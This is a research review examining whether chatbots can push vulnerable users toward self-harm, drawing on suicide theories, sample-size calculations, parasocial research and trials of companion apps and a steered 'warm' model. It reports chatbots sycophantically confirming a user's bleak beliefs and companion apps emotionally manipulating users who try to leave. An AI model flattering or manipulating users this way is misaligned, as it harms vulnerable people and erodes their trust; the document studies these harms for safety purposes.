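This chatbot can harm Owen just by agreeing with him, though it looks harmless because it doesn't favor any particular belief. He talks to it mostly at night, when he feels worst, so it confirms his bleak beliefs far more often than his hopeful ones. After a few months, he has heard dozens of times from a chatbot he has come to trust that he is right about being a burden. His beliefs could change a lot even if no one intends to change them.

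Persuasion has to be intentional, so this isn't persuasion and is probably best described as influence. Without the requirement of intention, a sad song or a long winter would count as persuading people. The developer wanted satisfied users but had no wish to convince Owen that he is a burden. A developer who learns about the pattern and leaves it in place may well be responsible for what follows, even without having tried to persuade anyone.

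A persuasion test would miss the effect of a chatbot that agrees with everyone, even if the test dropped the usual instruction to argue for something. Suppose an evaluator let the chatbot talk freely about the tax on second homes with a thousand people, half of them mildly in favour and half mildly against. Both halves would become more confident in their views, but the average rating would stay the same, so the evaluator would record no effect.

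Some evidence suggests that real conversations can look like this. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, a category that includes restating the user's point approvingly and attributing great significance to it. These users came to the study because something had gone wrong, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary users. It is also unclear from the logs whether the agreement deepened people's beliefs or whether people with firm beliefs drew more agreement.

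### From thinking about suicide to acting on it

Thomas Joiner's 2005 interpersonal theory of suicide explains suicidal thoughts and acts separately, whereas older theories offered one explanation for both. In Joiner's account, feeling like a burden and feeling that one does not belong produce the desire to die, but most people cannot easily act on it because humans are strongly disposed to avoid pain and death. A potentially lethal attempt also requires what Joiner calls capability, which people acquire through painful or frightening experiences that reduce their fear.

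Klonsky and May (2015), in *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, consider this separation at least as important as the details of Joiner's theory. They call it the "ideation-to-action" framework, and their own theory follows it:

1. Suicidal thoughts develop when a person is in pain, usually psychological pain, and has no hope that it will get better. Neither is enough alone.
2. The thoughts stay moderate as long as the person's connectedness is greater than the pain. If the pain is greater, the thoughts become a strong desire to die.
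3. A strong desire leads to an attempt only if the person has the capacity for one. Capacity can be dispositional (such as a low sensitivity to pain), acquired (as in Joiner's theory) or practical (knowledge and access).

Connectedness here usually means ties to other people, but it can also mean attachment to a job, a project or an interest. That definition could include attachment to a chatbot, though Klonsky and May weren't writing about chatbots.

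The theory was tested in an online survey of 910 American adults, with extra recruitment of people with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Pain and hopelessness together accounted for 41% of the variation in current suicidal thoughts, compared with 30% for Joiner's two factors. A lack of belonging correlated more strongly with suicidal thoughts among people high in both pain and hopelessness (0.36) than among everyone else (0.14), as the theory's second step predicts.

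The evidence for the third step was weaker. People who had attempted suicide scored higher on capacity than people who had only thought about it, but by just 0.42 SD, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Klonsky and May acknowledge that capacity explained only a small part of the difference. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether capacity came before the attempt or resulted from it.

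*Hopelessness predicts suicide ideation but not attempts* (Qiu, Klonsky and Klein) gives better support for the claim that suicidal thoughts and acts have partly different causes, because it followed 142 depressed patients for ten years. Even hopelessness, one of the factors that clinicians cite most often, predicted suicidal thoughts but not attempts. The sample is small for studying attempts.

The theory suggests that the five behaviours would affect different steps:

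| What the chatbot does | Is it persuasion? | What it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for self-harm | Yes | Hopelessness and the desire to die |
| Agrees with the user's own reasons | Only if it aims to strengthen them | Pain and hopelessness |
| Gives practical help | No | Practical capacity |
| Draws the user away from others | Sometimes, but about other people | Connectedness |
| Fails to respond to danger | No | Nothing directly, but it misses a chance to help |

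A chatbot could make many people think about suicide without making many of them attempt it. Another could make attempts more likely among people who already think about suicide, without changing what anyone believes. Etherson and colleagues report that only about a third of young people who have thoughts of self-harm or suicide act on them. But Teismann and colleagues cite a study in which 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported no earlier suicidal thoughts or plans, so a test that tracked thoughts would have given no warning of their attempts.

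These theories concern suicide, so they are a poorer guide to non-suicidal self-injury, which by definition involves no intent to die. Saltz and Leibowicz treat the two as distinct, even though both often occur in the same people.

### Why something small may matter

People in a suicidal crisis usually want to live as well as to die. In one survey that Teismann and colleagues cite, 94% of suicidal people had at some point debated with themselves whether to live or die. Estimates of how many are still undecided when they make an attempt vary widely. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* gives 41% to 50% from earlier studies, while *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites 85.4% among 888 people who had made an attempt. These estimates may refer to different moments in the crisis.

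The balance can also change quickly. When researchers asked people about active suicidal thoughts ten times a day for a week, 36% of the variation was within the same person. In some studies, up to 48% of people who had attempted suicide said they had made the decision less than ten minutes beforehand. According to Teismann and colleagues, a coincidence often ends such a crisis, such as a ringing phone or a cat scratching at the door.

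If Owen's wish to die rises for ten minutes, he may act on it, whereas a ten-minute rise in Ines's support for the tax has no consequences. In the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within 5 to 10 months. Such fading would be reassuring about many kinds of influence, but not about persuasion toward self-harm.

A chatbot that answers at the right moment might help in the way a ringing phone can, but how much a small kindness helps is uncertain. Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that there is little high-quality research on ambivalence, and much of it relies on what survivors remember. Trials of help after an attempt are a better source. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* covers 36 of them, and in the 23 studies that measured further attempts, people who received the extra help had 28% lower odds of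 making one. If 10 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 7 would with the extra help. But that help was often short psychotherapy, which had the strongest effect. Evidence on simple contact, such as a message or a call, was sparse, according to the National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*.

In one large trial, staff sent supportive letters for a year to veterans who had called a crisis line. The University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* reports that the letters did not reduce suicide attempts but led more veterans to use mental health care. Kind words from a chatbot might likewise help mainly by getting someone to see a clinician.

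Nobody could run the matching trial, in which people are given a small push toward self-harm. The closest evidence comes from *Reasons for living and dying in suicide attempters* (Brüdern, Stähli and colleagues, 2018), in which 60 patients who had attempted suicide were asked to write down up to five reasons for living and five for dying. The number of reasons for dying was strongly correlated with suicidal thoughts at the time (0.70), while the number of reasons for living was unrelated to them. If the link is causal, a chatbot that confirms one more reason for dying could do damage that a list of reasons to live would not undo. But more intense suicidal thoughts might equally bring more reasons for dying to mind. The sample was small, fewer than half of the patients gave complete answers over two years, and some earlier studies found that reasons for living protect people.

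### Asking about suicide does not plant the idea

In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) combined 18 studies and found that people had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts (a drop of 0.13 SD) after answering questions about suicide or seeing related material. They were also less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour. Ethics committees and clinicians have worried that even asking about suicide is risky, as it would be if people picked up the idea by hearing it mentioned.

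The drop in thoughts comes from comparing people before and after, and some of them might have improved anyway. *What's the harm in asking?* avoids this problem by combining eight studies that compared people who answered such questions with people who did not. It found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), which covers 13 articles, also found no significant harm. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment or assessment itself.) The evidence that asking is harmless is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps.

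A chatbot that asks Owen directly whether he is thinking about suicide isn't pushing him toward it, so a safety test that marked down every mention of suicide would penalise a good reply.

The finding doesn't extend to every conversation about suicide. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* notes that most of the studies used procedures of low to moderate intensity. In a study of internet users, *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, people who disclosed suicidal thoughts online later reported more of them. The disclosure may not have been the cause, since people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to disclose. Still, the reassuring evidence is about answering a researcher's question once, which is a different experience from discussing suicide every night with an AI that agrees.

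### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator had a perfect scale for the wish to die, and a chatbot that affected only a few users. As an illustration, say that 1% of users move by 2 SD toward self-harm and the rest don't move at all. The average shift is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.02 SD.

If a chatbot worsens one user in a hundred's score by 40 points on a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 20, the average changes by 0.4 points. A trial would need roughly 39,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that. In a typical study with 500 people in the chatbot group, about five would be affected, and ordinary variation in how people answer could easily hide the change in their scores. If the other 99% each became slightly happier, by a little over 0.02 SD, the average would improve and the chatbot would appear to be doing good.

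An evaluator could stop averaging and count a serious outcome, such as suicide attempts. This leads to a different problem, because the outcome is rare. Take another illustration, in which 0.5% of people in the control group have the outcome during the trial and 0.75% of people in the chatbot group do. The risk has risen by half. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

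n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, at which a trial of a harmless chatbot would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.0075,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.01242 ÷ 0.00000625 ≈ 15,600.

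The trial needs about 31,200 people. Around 78 in the control group and 117 in the chatbot group would have the outcome. Persuasion researchers have recruited more people than that, but for nine-minute conversations, while everyone in this trial would have to stay for months. If the outcome were ten times rarer, with rates of 0.05% and 0.075%, each group would need about 157,000 people.

These assumptions may be generous. If only 1% of users were susceptible, a quarter of them would have to come to harm to raise the overall rate by 0.25 percentage points. A smaller rise would be more plausible and harder to detect, but it could still matter a great deal. On a service with ten million users, a rise of 0.25 points would mean 25,000 more people harmed.

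### The beliefs that lead to self-harm

One possible objection is that this contrast between opinions and self-harm is overstated, because beliefs often contribute to self-harm and persuasion tests measure beliefs. A chatbot that can convince people that a conspiracy theory is false might also be able to convince them that nobody can help them, and a test could measure that change in belief.

In Joiner's theory, these beliefs would be "I am a burden" and "I don't belong anywhere". In Klonsky and May's, the main one is that the pain will never get better. Teismann and colleagues add the beliefs that one is trapped and that one's feelings are unbearable. The belief that nobody can help is closely related to hopelessness, and it might be especially harmful because it gives a person a reason not to ask for help.

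Questionnaires exist for several of these beliefs. Klonsky and May used a ten-item scale for burdensomeness and belonging, and a four-item scale for hopelessness. In their survey, current suicidal thoughts correlated with burdensomeness at 0.48 and with hopelessness at 0.57. But Conrad, Forkmann and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding suicidal ideation* that past studies often failed to confirm the validity of the belonging part of such scales.

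None of the persuasion tests compared earlier appears to include these beliefs. They cover taxes, petitions, conspiracy theories, money and health, or they count donations and codewords. An evaluator who wanted to add these beliefs could start safely by testing whether a chatbot can weaken the belief that nobody can help. A large effect would show that conversation can change such beliefs, but not how easily the same chatbot could strengthen them, least of all by agreeing with someone who already holds them.

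The objection is partly right. A test that measured these beliefs would be much more informative than one about taxes, and it could detect a chatbot that argues for self-harm, confirms a user's reasons, or perhaps leaves the user feeling more alone. But the same two beliefs were less closely related to past suicide attempts in Klonsky and May's survey, with correlations of 0.23 for burdensomeness and 0.20 for hopelessness. Part of the gap may come from comparing how people felt that week with attempts made years earlier. And no questionnaire about beliefs would detect a chatbot that gave Owen practical help or took no notice when he gave away his guitar.

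## Whether emotional attachment makes people easier to influence

Premise 3 is that attachment makes people easier to influence. If so, a reply that has little effect on a new user could have a large effect on someone like Owen, who has relied on his chatbot for months. He might trust it more, argue with it less or worry about losing it. Most of the research is about people's bonds with celebrities and other media figures, and it's unclear how much of it applies to chatbots.

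### From radio hosts to chatbots

Suppose Owen had spent his nights listening to a radio host instead of talking to a chatbot. He might feel that he knew the host well, but the host would never have heard of him and would say the same things if Owen stopped listening. Horton and Wohl had this kind of bond in mind. *The Impact of Fitness Influencers on a Social Media Platform* distinguishes the bond, which builds up over repeated contact, from parasocial interaction, which is the sense of a real exchange while the programme is on.

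The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain infants' bonds with their carers. The theory emphasizes need more than familiarity. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, apply it to chatbots. They say people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable, as a chatbot easily can. It is available at any hour for little or no money, and users don't worry about annoying it or being judged.

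The radio host can comfort Owen only if that night's programme happens to suit his mood, whereas the chatbot responds to what he has just written. If it has a memory, it can ask a week later how his job interview went, which he would take as a sign of caring if a friend did it. It is also available at three in the morning, when he most wants comfort. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, a review of 281 studies, lists real exchanges with a media figure among the factors that explain how strong the bond is. A chatbot that always answers might therefore produce stronger bonds than a radio host can.

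Forster (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, asks whether someone who finds Siri's voice soothing is in a parasocial relationship with it, given that Siri replies. Most of the handbook's contributors decline to draw a firm line. Findings about television presenters may not apply to chatbots, which might be more influential because they reply, or less influential because people discount what a machine tells them. *A meta analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* (2025), which pools 135 experiments, found that human influencers were more effective than virtual ones (computer-generated characters with social media accounts). But virtual influencers mostly address large audiences, so they are a poor model for a chatbot that has long conversations with one person.

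### What bonds with media figures do to persuasion

Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020) combined four decades of research in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* and found that people with stronger parasocial relationships tend to be more persuaded. This correlation doesn't establish that attachment makes people easier to persuade. For example, someone who already wants new running shoes may follow a runner who advertises them, and come to feel close to the runner as a result.

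An experiment can do better by varying who delivers the message. In *Promoting healthy foods in the new digital era on Instagram*, some participants saw a popular fitness influencer and others saw an invented one. People felt more parasocial interaction with the real influencer, and those who felt more of it were more inclined to buy the product. The researchers estimated that this increase in parasocial interaction raised purchase intentions by 0.75 on the study's scale. But among people who felt the same degree of parasocial interaction, the real influencer lowered purchase intentions by 0.71. The two effects nearly cancel, so using the real influencer instead of the invented one barely changed purchase intentions overall.

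The estimate of 0.75 is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the influencer, but not how close each participant felt. If some people are more enthusiastic about everything, they will report both more closeness and more interest in buying, even if neither causes the other.

Few of these studies are about attachment in the sense that matters for Owen. *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences* (Li, Wang and Tan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found only one that examined parasocial attachment. Forster notes that for decades researchers relied on surveys taken at a single time, which can't show how a bond develops. Several contributors to the handbook add that many studies in their areas measured something other than attachment, such as liking a figure or feeling similar to one. The research therefore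 gives some reason to think people buy things from figures they like, but it provides much less evidence about whether people who depend on someone for comfort also adopt that person's view of their life.

### Suicides after celebrity deaths

Research on celebrity suicides comes closer to measuring self-harm. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after media coverage. Across 14 studies of celebrity deaths, the rate was 13% higher afterwards (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), over a typical follow-up of four weeks. In a country that would otherwise have had 500 suicides in those weeks, that is about 65 more. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the Goethe novel that reportedly led to imitative suicides in the 1770s. Coverage of suicide in general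 had no detectable effect, with an estimated change of 0.2% for each additional article.

Some details suggest that a bond with the celebrity matters. The increase was 17% after the deaths of entertainers and 8% after those of other celebrities. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a literature review, reports that imitation mainly follows the deaths of entertainers and political figures, and not those of famous villains or the business elite. Audiences presumably feel closer to entertainers than to villains or business leaders.

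But these studies can't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of exposure. A popular entertainer's death gets more coverage, which reaches more people, and devoted fans probably read the most of it. Studies of entertainers also tended to examine a single famous death, so Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not tell which of these two features accounted for the larger increase. The studies count deaths in whole populations, so nobody knows whether the people who died felt any attachment to the celebrity.

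Part of the effect may not require an emotional bond. When the media reported the method, deaths by the same method rose by 30%, which looks more like an effect of information, similar to the practical help a chatbot might give. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that before-and-after comparisons can't establish causation, and that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the 13% estimate too high. The estimate fell to 10% when they left out two of the three studies about the same actor.

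### Stories of coping

Media stories can also lower risk. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. The evidence is better here because researchers can ethically run randomised trials of hopeful stories. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined six trials in which people read or watched someone's account of getting through a suicidal crisis, while a control group saw unrelated material. Among 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide, suicidal ideation was 0.22 SD lower in the group that saw the stories. Follow-ups lasted up to four weeks. The stories had no clear effect on whether people intended to seek help.

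Some evidence suggests an effect on deaths too. MedUni Vienna's *Media coverage of how people overcome crises can reduce suicide rates* (2021) describes an analysis of a 2017 hit song by the American rapper Logic about a young man who survives a crisis. Suicides in the US were 5.5% lower over the period studied. Like the celebrity research, this analysis compares suicides over time, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

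Stories of coping can apparently help even when the audience has no earlier bond with the person telling them. In *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025) showed half of 354 Austrian adults ten Instagram posts in which an influencer who had survived a suicide attempt offered encouragement and advice on coping. The researchers had invented the influencer, so nobody could have been following him beforehand. The other half saw ten posts about boy scouts. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 2.03 to 1.33 among people who saw the hopeful posts, and from 1.89 to 1.86 among the others. The fall was larger for people who started with higher scores.

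This estimate of the effect is probably too large. Immediately after reading posts about reasons for living, participants rated how important various reasons for living were to them. They may have repeated what they had just read, or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Some participants also came from one researcher's social network. The smaller estimate from the combined trials is a better guide.

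Neither body of research isolates the effect of attachment. The celebrity studies compare periods with and without coverage, and don't measure how close people felt to the celebrity. The coping trials randomise who sees a story, but don't vary whether the audience already knows the storyteller.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some of the most relevant chatbot experiments are in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave and whether the response keeps the user talking. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, and more than half the time in some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

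The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. The rates were 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

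Each conversation started from a new account or a fresh chat, so the manipulation did not depend on a long relationship. It isn't clear how much of the manipulation the companies intended. On some apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive reply may come from how someone wrote the character. But the contrast with Flourish suggests companion apps don't have to behave this way.

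In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how often each tactic appeared among the manipulative replies in the audit and what people did in the experiment. One reply in the audit could use several tactics.

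| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something left to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
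| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and to need them | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, but the one that appealed most directly to a bond was the least effective. The hint at something left to say, which the researchers call a "fear of missing out" tactic, worked by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, often to complain, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving.

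These results concern a narrow kind of influence. A message like "before you go, I want to say one more thing" invites a reply, and people can stay another 80 seconds to hear the rest without changing their beliefs. But the experiment does show that, after a 15-minute conversation, a chatbot can get people to act against an intention they have just stated.

A later experiment suggests that neediness puts strangers off. Each of 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the claim to need the user and 74 after the grabbed arm. The hint at something left to say, which was the most effective tactic, averaged 43, no different from the neutral goodbye.

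### Five minutes, fifteen minutes and four months

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether a longer conversation makes the tactic stronger, which comes close to testing premise 3. They thought it might, because people would have time to build rapport, but also that it might not, because people can be curious without rapport. In their Study 3, 1,160 American adults talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes. After they said goodbye, half received a neutral reply and half received a reply hinting that there was something left to say.

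The hint again kept people talking, and there was no sign that it worked better after 15 minutes of conversation than after 5, whether the researchers counted seconds, messages or words. With about 290 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably have detected a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the hint's effect on time was about one standard deviation. The result therefore rules out a large boost from ten extra minutes but not a small one.

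This counts against a simple version of premise 3, in which every extra minute with a chatbot makes a person easier to influence. It also weakens any suggestion that emotional tactics work only on attached users, and it means that new users can be influenced as well.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether months of attachment would increase influence, because even the people in the longer condition had only just met Jessie. If Owen talks to his chatbot for an hour a night, he will have spent about 120 hours with it after four months, which is 720 times the ten-minute difference between the experiment's conditions.

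The hours are only part of the difference. According to attachment theory, a bond forms when someone in distress repeatedly turns to a partner and finds them reliable. Owen comes back by choice after bad days, the chatbot remembers him, and he has begun to miss it when he is away. The researchers paid the participants to talk to Jessie once. They asked them about curiosity and enjoyment but did not measure attachment, so we don't know whether the longer conversation produced more of it.

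Study 3 also used the tactic least likely to depend on a bond. The researchers chose it because it had worked best, and it had done so by making people curious. Tactics based on guilt are more likely to depend on a bond, since people tend to feel guilty toward those they are close to. De Freitas and colleagues say that longer or more intimate relationships could strengthen tactics based on guilt or obligation. An appeal like "I need you" annoyed many people who had known the companion for 15 minutes, but Owen might find it hard to refuse.

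### How attachment could lead to influence

Premise 3 would be more convincing with evidence for each step between feeling attached and being influenced. Researchers have proposed several routes, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

One way attachment could make people easier to influence is by increasing trust. According to *COVID-19 messages in sponsored social media posts*, earlier studies found that people who felt more parasocial interaction with an influencer also saw the influencer as more credible. Owen may likewise believe his chatbot because it has been kind to him, even when its kindness has no bearing on whether it is right. But people may also grow attached to those they already believe.

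Attached people might also argue back less. There is good reason to think that people argue less with an AI, though not because of attachment. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

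The reason seems to be that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. This affects people even in their first conversation with a chatbot, so ordinary persuasion tests already include it. Attachment could even reduce the effect. If Owen comes to think of his chatbot as having a mind of its own, he may feel it's worth trying to change its mind and start arguing again. Or he may let things pass to keep the peace, as people do with friends. Tomaino's experiments can't show which is more likely.

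The habit of self-disclosure is better documented. People grow closer as they confide in each other, and Hwang and colleagues report that users tell chatbots highly personal things that they would not tell another human. This could increase influence by giving the chatbot personal details to use in its replies. If Owen has explained why he feels like a burden, a chatbot that agrees with him can repeat his own reasons. Personalisation added little in the levers study, but the models there knew far less about people than a chatbot they regularly confide in would. Nobody has shown that months of confidences make a chatbot more persuasive.

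The wish to please appears in the farewell experiments. Among people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, 43% answered politely, even though the companion was a machine they had just met. One person reassured it that it had been "more than enough", and another offered to come back after eight in the evening. Being polite took only a few seconds, though, and accepting a chatbot's opinion to avoid hurting it would be a much bigger concession. Attachment might make the wish to please stronger, but these experiments didn't test that.

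The idea that fear of losing the bond makes people easier to influence is more speculative. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work on Replika users who felt something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic roleplay feature. This shows that some users feel a loss deeply, but not that fear of such a loss changes what they believe or do. Owen might avoid disagreeing with his chatbot because he is afraid it will turn cold, but he may not be afraid if he has noticed that it never does.

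The last route is that attached people hear fewer competing opinions. If Owen has stopped answering his friends, nobody is left to tell him that he isn't a burden, and the chatbot's replies influence him more because he gets no others. Research on media figures gives this little support. Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant link between a lack of social ties and parasocial relationships, which fits the view that such bonds extend people's social lives rather than replace them. A chatbot could differ, because talking to it can replace an evening with friends in a way that liking a singer doesn't. Interviews with companion users are relevant here, but it remains a conjecture that isolation makes a chatbot more persuasive.

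Experiments with chatbots have shown that people argue back less and that emotional messages can delay their leaving. There is also evidence that users are polite to chatbots and confide in them. All of this can happen without attachment. The evidence linking a stronger bond to more trust or persuasion comes from research on media figures and is mostly correlational. Months of attachment could plausibly make Owen more likely to accept what his chatbot tells him about himself, but this is still a conjecture. Some trials set out to show that attachment grows over weeks of use, but that finding would not be enough to confirm the conjecture.

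## What trials lasting weeks show

Premise 4 is that attachment to chatbots grows with sustained use. The argument also assumes that a chatbot's influence builds up over time, which is a separate claim. Several trials have had people talk to a chatbot repeatedly for days or weeks. They provide a fair amount of evidence about attachment but much less about influence.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

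The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most informative because it varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. It ran in spring 2025 with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to resemble the population in age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and 1,820 reached the final session.

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to the internal ones. If h is the model's internal list at one stage of its processing and v is the steering vector, the modified model continues with

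h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot is at its warmest. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows an interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it is the ordinary model. The trial also used −0.5 and 0.5. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have undone it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. When the researchers tried such requests on the steered model, its behaviour hardly changed.

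Each person was also randomly assigned a subject (personal and emotional topics or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. People were randomly assigned to chatbots within each trial but not to the trials themselves, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are less reliable than comparisons between warm and cold chatbots.

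Warmer versions of the model also agreed with users more. The model's score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly more extreme than the trial's. Some of the effects that the trial attributes to warmth may therefore come from the model's agreement.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but not always, as when someone keeps scrolling through a feed an hour after it stopped being fun.

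After every conversation in the trial, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, they rated the warm chatbots (those with λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, which made no effort to befriend them. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between warm and cold chatbots at any point.

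The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which people reported once a week by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, it averaged 6.04 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. People who talked to warm chatbots also felt more understood (by 10.34 points), relied on the chatbot slightly more and were slightly more comfortable confiding in it. At the end, they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.83 points).

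Because users were randomly assigned to chatbots, these differences are good evidence that making a chatbot warmer can make users more attached to it. But they don't show that attachment grows with use, since a six-point gap could have been there from the first week.

### Whether attachment grew over the month

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points per week across all the chatbots, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. In the earlier weeks, being sad that the conversations were "finished this week" meant being sad about a weekend without them, but in the fourth week they were over for good. People may therefore have been answering what was in effect a different question. This makes it harder to tell whether the bond had deepened, though it doesn't make the sadness less real.

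People's sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.70 points per week, and it fell faster with warm chatbots. People became sadder about losing the chatbot while feeling less connected to it, so the results support premise 4 on one measure at most.

The conversations about personal matters give the premise more support. People in that group relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. The gap in comfort with confiding more than doubled, from 4.15 to 9.26 points. Owen's conversations are mostly of this kind. (A gap can also widen because the lower group falls, so these figures don't establish how much reliance rose in absolute terms.)

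Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would be shut down and could either leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in the single-session trial, perhaps out of politeness.

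The average also combines people whose liking and wanting of the chatbot changed in different ways over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people, and both fell for 18.1%. Another 23.0% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign of dependency forming. This pattern was about nine percentage points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed policy with a cold one.

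"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The sorting uses only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point or two as the novelty wore off counts the same as someone who could hardly bear to stop. Separation distress also rose generally in the last week, so many people would have fallen into the "wanting more" half for that reason alone. The randomised difference between the groups is more informative than the 23.0%, though still far from a clinical measure of dependence.

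Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment. An evaluator who looked only for extreme cases, such as chatbots that declare their love, would miss the ones people get most attached to.

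### What else changed after a month

The trial found no health benefit from the warm chatbots. Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between users of warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this boost shrank over the month.

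People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. However, they were no worse off than people who had only one session, and the policy group was slightly better off than the one-session group. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed opportunity more than as harm.

These results count against both the strong form of the rival view, in which chatbots that befriend people protect them, and the idea that such chatbots harm the average user. But they can't rule out serious harm to one user in a hundred, which might shift the average by only 0.02 SD, well inside the confidence interval. The trial also recruited from the general population, so it included few people in crisis. And the researchers gave every participant a button for stopping a conversation and reporting harm.

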